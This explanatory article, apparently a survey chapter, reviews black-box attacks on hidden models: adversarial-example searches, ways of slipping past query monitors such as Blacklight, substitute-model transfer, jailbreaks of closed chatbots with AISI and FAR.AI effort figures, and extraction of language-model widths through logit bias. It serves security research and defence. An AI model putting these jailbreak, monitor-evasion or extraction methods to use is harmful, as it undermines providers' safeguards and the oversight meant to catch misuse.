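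Random search attacks do not use gradients. Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, recolours a randomly placed square as strongly as the distortion limit allows. It keeps the change if the model's score moves in the attacker's favour, discards it otherwise, and tries another square. In one of Suya and colleagues' tests, Square Attack's random starting pattern fooled the network on about 35% of images with a single query. Average query counts can therefore hide a mixture of very easy images and much harder ones.

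### What showing only the top scores achieves

A service with thousands of labels often returns scores for only the most likely few. This hardly affects an attacker who will accept any wrong label. The correct label stays at the top until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can see its score throughout, and most score-based attacks need only that score.

Forcing a particular wrong label is harder, because that label may not appear in the list. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for this situation. They adapted Square Attack for the same purpose by starting from a picture that already has the wanted label and moving gradually towards the original. With only the top score visible and up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the earlier attack, but it usually did worse than SignFlip, a decision-based attack that ignores the score.

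An attacker can always ignore extra information, so these weak results suggest that researchers haven't yet found a good way to use partial scores. With 10,000 queries, the best attack using full scores succeeded almost every time, while the best decision-based attack succeeded about 20% of the time. Hiding the scores did protect against attacks with this goal, but a better attack using the top scores could reduce that protection.

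### Searching with verdicts alone

An attacker who sees only the model's labels has to work near the boundary between two labels, where a small change to the input can change the label. The Boundary Attack, from Wieland Brendel and colleagues in 2018, starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else. The attacker moves this image towards the original until the label is about to change. The attacker then takes random steps along the boundary, keeps those that still get a different label from the original, and moves slightly closer to the original after each one. The final image looks like the original but still gets a different label.

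HopSkipJump (2020) makes the walk less random. At a point on the boundary, it tries many small random changes and records which side each one lands on. It then reverses the sign of the changes that land on the correct side and averages them all to estimate which way the boundary faces. The attack moves further into the wrong side, then searches back towards the original. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that, against an undefended network, the Boundary Attack needs about 30,000 to 35,000 queries and HopSkipJump about 20,000 to 24,000.

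Newer attacks don't estimate the direction of the boundary. RayS (2020) fixes a pattern v that brightens some pixels and darkens the others, all by the same amount, and measures how strongly the attacker must apply it:

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the target misjudges x + r·v.

RayS then looks for the pattern with the smallest g. In an invented image with four pixels, brightening all four changes the verdict at r = 0.5. Reversing the first two pixels lowers this to 0.3, so the attacker keeps the reversal. Reversing the last two as well raises it to 0.6, so the attacker undoes that change and moves on to single pixels. On a real image, RayS starts with halves and goes on to quarters, eighths and smaller parts.

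Each measurement of g requires a binary search, which uses up queries. ADBA, a successor to RayS, tests two candidate patterns at the best strength found so far. If only one of them fools the target, ADBA keeps that one without further measurement.

DPAttack (Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves on the starting pattern of RayS and ADBA, which begin by changing every pixel in the same direction. It begins with a blocky pattern based on how the image's detail is divided between coarse and fine structure, then reverses whole patches instead of arbitrary stretches of pixels. On one network, its starting pattern had to change pixel values by 0.078 on average to change the network's decision, where 1 is the full range of brightness, compared with 0.518 for RayS and 0.354 for ADBA.

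The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded within a given number of queries, according to Liu and colleagues. Any wrong label counted as success.

| Target and images | Largest change per pixel value | Query limit | HopSkipJump (2020, history) | RayS (2020, history) | ADBA | DPAttack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
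| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP model, ObjectNet | 0.05 | 50 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| CLIP model, ObjectNet | 0.05 | 1,000 | 25.0% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| CLIP model, ObjectNet | 0.05 | 15,000 | 33.0% | 91.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

These figures are for the version of DPAttack that chooses its own block size, which takes about 15 queries per image. Another version succeeds on 37% of the ImageNet pictures within ten queries, but it uses whichever block size did best overall in the tests, which an attacker facing a new target wouldn't know.

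These tests put HopSkipJump at a disadvantage because they limit the change to each pixel, while HopSkipJump searches for a small total change. Each test used 200 images, so differences of a few points may be chance. Average query counts are even easier to misread because they cover only successful attempts. With a limit of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump averaged 164 and RayS 312, so HopSkipJump looks more efficient even though it failed on four out of five images.

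The large gain at 50 queries is probably real. Attacks on models that withhold their scores used to take tens of thousands of queries, but an attacker who wants any mistake on an ordinary network can now succeed with a few dozen. More robust models are still harder to attack. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images against an adversarially trained ImageNet network and on 21% against a CIFAR-10 one, hardly better than RayS at 44.5% and 20.5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a particular label remains more difficult.

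### Combining a substitute with queries

Hybrid attacks use a substitute model to reduce the number of queries to the target. The attacker can use the substitute to find a promising starting image or choose directions to test. The attacker can also use the target's outputs to make the substitute more like the target, which overlaps with model copying.

One of Suya and colleagues' re-tests shows how much this can save. An attack called ODS-RGF, which takes its directions from substitutes, had beaten Square Attack in its developers' comparison, where Square Attack had no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same four substitutes. Their hybrid version of Square Attack first tried examples made on the substitutes, then ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed.

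| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid of transfer and Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

If transfer takes one query when it works and the remaining images take 2,317 queries on average, an overall average of 117 means that about 95% of the images transferred on the first query. With poor substitute models, the attacker would need almost as many queries as with Square Attack alone.

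Suya and colleagues also found few attacks for what may be the most realistic case, an attacker with plenty of data that doesn't quite match the target's. The published figures are therefore a better guide to attackers who have excellent substitutes for the target's data, or none at all, than to attackers in between.

### Watching for similar queries

An attack that refines one image sends the target many nearly identical copies of it, and a provider can look for these. In 2020 Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed comparing each query with earlier ones from the same account. An attacker can evade this by using several accounts. Blacklight (2022) compares queries from all accounts. It rounds off the pixel values, computes short fingerprints of many small stretches of the image, and flags the query if too many match those of an earlier one.

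Harmless queries can also resemble each other. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries. At its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 attack sequences, but also 96 to 100 of every 100 harmless sequences of stills from a fixed camera. When they tuned it for overall accuracy, it raised no false alarms but caught only 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet.

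Attackers can also adapt to the monitoring. OARS, which Ryan Feng and colleagues published in 2023, probes the monitor to find how much random noise makes two queries look unrelated, then adds that much noise during the attack. In tests by Lee and colleagues on 20 ImageNet pictures, OARS got HopSkipJump past Blacklight 35% of the time, using about 23,000 queries when it succeeded, and the Boundary Attack 55% of the time, using about 41,000. No attack succeeded on CIFAR-10.

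DPAttack gets past Blacklight with far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues allowed 100 queries per image and counted any alarm as a failed attack. Blacklight caught nearly all the older attacks, on average within 2 to 11 queries. It also caught DPAttack about three-quarters of the time, but when the researchers added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight raised no alarms and the attack succeeded on 43% of images.

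Lee and colleagues propose a monitor that also examines how the target's confidence changes. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so confidence in the original label tends to drift, whereas in stills from a camera it should only fluctuate. The monitor groups similar images, using secret random numbers to make the comparison harder to fool. Once a group has at least 15 images, a statistical test checks whether successive confidence scores are related. The monitor flagged all the attack sequences on both datasets and none of the harmless ones.

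The developers ran these tests themselves, and they tested OARS only against the part that compares images. OARS never succeeded, but with 20 images per dataset, a true success rate of up to 14% would be consistent with that result. An attacker who knew about the confidence test might mix in other queries to hide the drift. Drift might also occur without an attack, for example when a camera watches a street at dusk.

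Detection speed could be a bigger problem. On ImageNet, the monitor needed up to 45 queries on average to identify an attack, and DPAttack fooled an ImageNet network on 55% of images within 50 queries. Neither group tested its method against the other's, but a monitor that needs dozens of queries may often detect an attack too late. A pure transfer attack gives the monitor nothing to compare, because the attacker sends only the finished image.

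Even without such a monitor, an attacker can lose accounts because of flagged queries, and an attack on images can use up far more accounts than the spammer did in the word filter example. Suppose again that a service closes an account after ten flagged queries, and that it flags half the queries in an attack near the boundary. An attack of 23,000 queries would then use up 1,150 accounts. DPAttack averaged 131 queries on ImageNet with a limit of 1,000, and an attack of that length would use up about seven accounts.

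An attacker can also reduce the number of flagged queries by sending more queries in total. A binary search takes ten queries to locate the boundary to one part in 1,000, and the filter flags about five of them. The attacker could instead start on the permitted side and move towards the boundary in large steps until the filter flags a query, then go back one step and continue in small ones. With well-chosen steps, this takes at most 45 queries, and the filter flags no more than two. This method is better if avoiding one flagged query is worth sending more than about a dozen ordinary ones, but the provider receives several times as many similar images.

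## Tests against commercial services whose models are secret

When researchers attack a company's live service, the company decides what they know about the model, and they may never learn why an attack worked or failed. Laboratory comparisons, in which researchers choose what the attacker knows, are far more common, but tests on live services are the most direct evidence of what hiding a model achieves in practice.

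### Training a substitute on the target's own labels

In the mid-2010s, MetaMind, Amazon and Google each ran a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data and kept the model on its own servers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to all three services and then attacked the trained models. They couldn't see the parameters or architecture, and they used only the label each service returned for an image, ignoring the probabilities that Amazon also returned.

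Their attack builds a substitute model from the target's answers:

1. The attacker collects a few images, such as ten of each digit, and has the target label them.
2. The attacker trains a substitute on these labels.
3. For each image x with label y, the attacker makes a new image x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's score for label y and λ is the step size, here 0.1.
4. The target labels the new images, and the attacker adds them to the collection and trains the substitute again.

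The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's boundary. Sending random noise to the target instead did not help train the substitute. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

Against MetaMind, the researchers started with 150 digits from the MNIST test set. They used the finished substitute to alter 10,000 images with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them. To check whether the attack depended on starting with images so similar to the training data, they repeated it with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The rate fell only to 78.72%. The two substitutes had accuracies of just 81.2% and 67%, but the attack only requires a substitute whose gradient resembles the target's.

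Papernot and colleagues compared two kinds of substitute for Amazon's and Google's models, a neural network and logistic regression (a simple linear method). The table gives the share of altered images that each company's model misclassified.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
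| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, chosen more carefully | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

All three companies' models misread 5% to 8% of ordinary digits anyway, so the attack doesn't account for every error.

According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a form of logistic regression, which probably explains why the logistic regression substitute did so well after 800 queries. The researchers couldn't find out what type of model Google used. Google's model was slightly harder to fool at first, but after 1,200 more queries the attack worked about as well on it as on Amazon's.

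The method also got past some defences. The researchers trained their own network to resist small changes, then tested two attacks on it. A direct attack using the network's gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time, and an attack through a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Athalye and colleagues later described this pattern, in which an attacker with less information does better, as a warning sign that a defence has only hidden the gradient. When the researchers trained the network to resist larger changes, the substitute attack succeeded 1.31% of the time.

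Papernot and colleagues informed all three companies but don't describe any response. Their targets were easier to attack than most commercial systems, since the task was reading digits and the models were trained automatically in the researchers' own accounts.

### Making Google Cloud Vision see a dog

Two years later, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose model Google had trained on its own data. The service chose from several thousand labels, but Google didn't publish the list. For each image, it returned up to ten labels with confidence scores that weren't probabilities.

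The researchers wanted the service to label a picture of skiers "dog". They started from a photograph of a dog and gradually turned it into the skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels throughout. The final picture looked like the skiers, and no pixel value differed from the original skiers picture by more than a tenth of the full range. The service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91% and "snow" with a score of 84%.

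This example is one picture, and the paper gives no query count for it and no response from Google. The paper's success rates come from attacks on an ImageNet network that the researchers ran on their own machine, where they tried to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label.

| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
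| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries by more than 200 without stopping the attack. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Clarifai, another image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the three attacks would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500 per image. These figures are out of date because later attacks need far fewer queries. In 2019, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, by Guo, Gardner and colleagues, described an attack on the same Google service using a score-based method that took fewer than 20 lines of code.

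An attacker could also make adversarial images without querying the target. In 2017 Yanpei Liu and colleagues used several public networks to make such images, then sent them to Clarifai. According to Ilyas and colleagues, only 18% of the images meant to get a particular wrong label got it.

### An email filter that gave away its scores

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. Its filter put the spam scores for each message in a header, a block of technical information that most readers never see. Researchers collected these scores and trained a copy of the scoring model. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, records that they used the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that scored well, and that they got past the live system. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* identifies the researchers as being from the security firm Silent Break Security and lists the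 case as an exercise rather than a crime.

Proofpoint had hidden the model but accidentally turned a decision-based problem into a score-based one by including the model's scores in email headers. An outsider normally wouldn't see the headers of mail delivered to someone else. But if a message went to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return it to the sender with the scores attached.

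The case entered a US government catalogue of security flaws in March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the researchers had copied only an intermediate score from one spam engine, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient in real time. The copied engine didn't screen for viruses, and Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.

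The newer engine is probably the stronger part of this defence. Frequent updates make a copy obsolete only if they change the weights enough, and the response doesn't state how much the weights changed. It also omits the number of messages the researchers sent and the share that got through, so there is no success rate to compare with the company's low rating.

Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached a server that might return it. Customers could also remove the header, which had been giving attackers useful feedback. The company said removing it would not make the filter less effective.

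### Gmail's file sorter

The best-documented test on a live security product is also unusual, because the company first published the model and then replaced it with a hidden one. Gmail doesn't run every malware scanner on every attachment. A model called Magika helps to identify the file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right specialised scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tried to make Magika misidentify malware, so that a PDF, for instance, would go to a scanner for Windows programs. (Milad Nasr also led *The Attacker Moves Second*, which is a separate study.)

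Google had released Magika as open source. The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, guessed that Gmail was running the same version and confirmed this by sending files to Gmail. The scanners were still hidden, but the attack on Magika was white-box, so the researchers could compute Magika's gradients without sending queries.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. In tests on seven common formats, the researchers changed only bytes that didn't affect how the file worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

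With Gmail's permission, they then sent one malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, and they also had to get it past Gmail's other file-type checks in a way that might make it harder for some recipients to open. This shows that the whole system could fail, but one file isn't enough to show how often.

The researchers next measured what Google would gain by keeping the deployed model secret. They assumed the attacker still knew the design and could collect similar data.

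Google retrained the same design from a different random start to get a model with new parameters. An attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with 90% for the white-box attack. But an attacker who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the white-box rate. Hiding which bytes the model reads was a stronger defense, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes that read different bytes succeeded more than 90% of the time.

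Adversarial training instead made the model less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the model was trained to resist ten changed bytes, and below 90% when it was trained to resist 15.

The chosen defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many. More rounds would spread the effect of each byte so widely that the model could no longer learn much from the file. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes with different keys succeeded only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

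This gives a machine learning system something close to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker may know the method and the training procedure, and lacks only the key and the model trained with it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the system, or someone who can make enough queries, could still defeat the protection. Changing a large number of bytes at random sometimes defeats it too.

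Google deployed the defence in Gmail, and the researchers report that none of their attacks works there any more. But the 20% figure comes from their own transfer tests, and the paper reports no independent attack on the new system. The researchers also point out that publishing Magika had helped outsiders both find and exploit its weaknesses.

### From open chatbots to closed ones

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues tested the substitute method on chatbots by using the gradients of open models to create jailbreaks. Some of these also worked on closed chatbots, often on OpenAI's and rarely on Anthropic's. One of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the team suggested that this might explain why the jailbreaks worked better on OpenAI's models. If so, that open model was a substitute trained on the target's outputs, like the one Papernot and colleagues built, although its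 developers had not intended it as one.

Transfer of this kind has proved unreliable. Nicholas Meade and colleagues reported in 2024 that it was poor and inconsistent even among 13 open models.

By contrast, the summary of a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading systems. It gives no success rates. The two findings may be compatible, since a jailbreak in ordinary language could exploit something many chatbots have in common, while text tuned to one model's parameters may depend on features specific to that model.

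### How long it takes to break a chatbot

Independent evaluators now often report the effort an attack takes, because a success rate is not very informative when almost every system eventually fails. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found one for every system it had tested.

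It also reported large differences in effort. The table gives the time its experts needed in four comparisons. Some of the five-hour figures come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of AISI's red team, which plays the attacker.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
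| Recent models from two companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes for other misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Open and closed weights | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The 15-fold difference in attack time in the last row seems to reflect the safeguards around the particular closed model that took five hours, more than the secrecy of its weights. A model from a less protective company, in the second row, took only 30 minutes, and AISI says that open models take about as long to break as the less well-defended closed ones.

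Keeping the weights private lets a company enforce those safeguards. Someone who downloads a model can remove them cheaply, and its developer can't repair the downloaded copies. A company that runs the model itself can add monitoring and fix weaknesses as people report them. Davies attributes the recent improvement mainly to this kind of investment. More capable models weren't much harder to attack, and in data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

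These times are for specialists, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. AISI also works with several of the companies, so its position differs from an ordinary outsider's. Davies says his team found and reported attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's filters, and helped the companies fix the vulnerabilities.

Attacks still succeed against newer systems. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

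For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four commercial models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It then calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, as a measure of the effort required.

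The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5. All four models are run as closed services, so hiding the weights can't explain the difference.

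Even the higher figure covers only one method of attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI says a skilled attacker could do better than its automated search, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security.

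Hours and dollars are also hard to compare. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and FAR.AI's dollar figures depend on its own tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a common scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to deploy, and how much it adds to an attacker's abilities and over what range. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

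### Moving targets and missing failures

A published attack result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. By 2018 Google had replaced the prediction service that Papernot and colleagues attacked, and it changed Gmail's model before the Magika paper came out. Published success rates go out of date sooner when companies respond responsibly to reports. Attackers also improve, so a safeguard that took experts seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time now.

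Researchers also choose targets for reasons that affect the result. They chose Magika partly because its parameters were public. Papernot and colleagues needed a service that would train a model for them, and AISI gets its closest access from companies willing to cooperate. These targets are not a random sample of commercial systems, so averaging the attacks' success rates wouldn't give the chance of breaking the next system.

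The most serious gap is probably unpublished failures. Suppose 20 teams attack a service and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%, and on average two will. If only the successful teams publish, readers will see, on average, two successful attacks and none of the 18 failures. FAR.AI's leaderboard partly avoids this because it applies the same attacks to every model and includes the models that withstood them. In the older tests, an attack that worked on one picture of skiers may be typical, or it may be a rare success among unreported failures.

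## Recovering withheld details through a public interface

A service's answers depend on the parameters its owner is hiding, so an attacker can use queries to work out what those parameters are or learn something about them. In model extraction, an attacker may want the exact parameters, a copy that behaves like the original, or a single fact such as the model's size. Researchers call all of this "stealing", but a company whose parameters leak has lost its model, which is much more serious than revealing the parameter count, a figure OpenAI published for GPT-2.

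### Solving for the parameters

Exact recovery is easy when the model is simple and the service returns precise confidence scores, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a confidence p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The attacker can undo the last step, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and one constant β, so d + 1 suitable queries determine all of them.

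Suppose the PDF detector from earlier used only scripts (weight 2) and fonts (weight −0.5), with β = −1, and returned its confidence that a file is malicious. Three queries are enough:

| Scripts | Fonts | Confidence p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | β = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | Weight on scripts = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | Weight on fonts = −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5 |

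The queries have to differ enough to separate the two weights. If every file had equal numbers of scripts and fonts, the attacker would learn only the sum of the weights. Rounding the confidences to whole percentages would hardly protect this detector, since the attacker would still get weights of about 1.99 and −0.52. Returning only verdicts would help more, because the verdicts for the three files (legitimate, malicious and legitimate) are consistent with infinitely many other weights.

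On Amazon's prediction service, Tramèr and colleagues copied one logistic regression model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the larger attack would have cost about 74 cents. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts.

Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, don't yield equations of this kind. But the confidence a tree returns depends on the path an input takes through it, so the attacker can often tell when a changed input has moved to a different path. This was enough to copy two trees on another service, BigML, using 1,150 queries for one and 4,013 for the other.

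When the service returned only labels, the team used methods including an extension of Lowd and Meek's search. The copies still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for some types of model the attack needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Equation-solving also requires the attacker to know the model's architecture, according to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022). Even a perfect copy may soon be out of date. According to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017), real attackers probably wouldn't aim for one, partly because companies adjust their models so often.

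Researchers later recovered some small neural networks almost exactly. Their methods don't work on commercial language models, which are far larger and use more complicated components. These models also take words as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount and see how the output changes.

### Why a language model's scores reveal its width

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got around this by starting with the model's last layer. A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to produce a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, while the published widths of large models are typically a few thousand. The model therefore produces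 far more scores than there are numbers in the hidden state.

For example, in a hypothetical model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four words, each word's score is a weighted sum of the two numbers in the hidden state.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (secret) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Word 1, weights (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Word 2, weights (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
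| Word 3, weights (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Word 4, weights (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that column C equals column B minus column A. Any further prompt also gives a combination of the first two columns, because a hidden state of two numbers can vary in only two independent ways. The attacker concludes that the width is two. In general, if Q is the matrix of scores and H the matrix of hidden states, then Q = W·H, and the rank of Q (its number of independent columns) can't exceed the width h. Once the attacker has collected more than h sufficiently varied outputs, the rank stays at h.

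Computers round their numbers, so real outputs are never exact combinations of each other. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate how much each additional independent direction contributes and look for a sudden drop. For five of the six open models they tested, this gave the width to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision the model effectively uses only 757 directions.

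The same calculation recovers W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. Doubling every hidden state and halving every weight in W would leave the scores unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the altered model from the original.

Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but it also let customers set a "logit bias", which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. With a large enough bias, an attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five, read their values relative to the token that normally ranked first, and subtract the bias. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, though finding the width alone requires scores for only slightly more tokens than the width.

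OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models and confirmed the widths they found, so this evidence is unusually solid.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published, at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
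| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published, at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last layer contains a small share of a large model's parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, it has 32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 131 million, or about 2% of the total.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 but suggested that the true figure was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the measurement. This is plausible but uncertain, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. They inferred from 4,096 that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, although its total could be much higher if only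 part of the network runs at a time.

### How providers limited their interfaces

Google changed its interface after the researchers reported the attack, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024, according to the team's post about *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. One OpenAI customer wrote in a forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, that since about 4 March the bias no longer removed tokens from the list of top log-probabilities, and that the list could now include 20 tokens instead of five. If so, OpenAI had disabled the combination the attack relied on while showing customers more scores.

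Carlini and colleagues had suggested separating the two features, because the attack was about ten times cheaper with both. Removing the bias entirely would be safer, but customers use it to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would keep some of that control and still stop the attack. A provider could also mislead the attacker by adding extra dimensions filled with random noise. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

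If a provider hides the log-probabilities but still lets users adjust a token's bias, an attacker can raise the bias until the model chooses that token. The amount required reveals the token's score. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that hiding the log-probabilities would raise the cost of mapping the outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from $512 to about $16,400, which a competitor could easily afford.

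Recent papers differ somewhat on what providers now allow. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial providers return a log-probability only for the token the model produces and no longer offer a bias. But *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 probabilities as the typical maximum, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still offering a bias. The rules probably vary between providers and between models from the same provider.

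These restrictions also take a useful tool away from outside researchers. Each model can produce a different set of score combinations, which works as a fingerprint. If the scores change but the fingerprint doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If both change, it has probably retrained the whole model. This would help researchers detect the silent updates that make attacks on closed services so hard to reproduce. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm and that providers needn't change their interfaces. In a blog post, *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, timotheechauvin makes a narrower case for returning log-probabilities, especially from open-weight and less advanced models, where copying isn't a threat.

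### What restricted outputs still reveal

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identify the number format of a model's scores from a short list of log-probabilities. Each format can represent only certain values, and converting scores to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same unknown amount. The attacker looks for a shift that returns all 20 numbers to values the format allows. A single request was enough to show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a 16-bit one. The format reveals something about a provider's running costs but little about how to fool its model.

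Ellis and colleagues tried to recover the architecture from one log-probability per token and the service's response time. Their method, NightVision, uses prompts for which the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It samples each prompt many times, until the same large set of tokens has appeared after many different prompts. The log-probabilities then form a matrix like the one above, which the attacker can use to estimate the width. The model must also process the whole prompt before it produces its first token, and how this delay grows with prompt length depends on the model's width and depth (its number of layers). The attacker can therefore use the timing to estimate the depth and the number of parameters.

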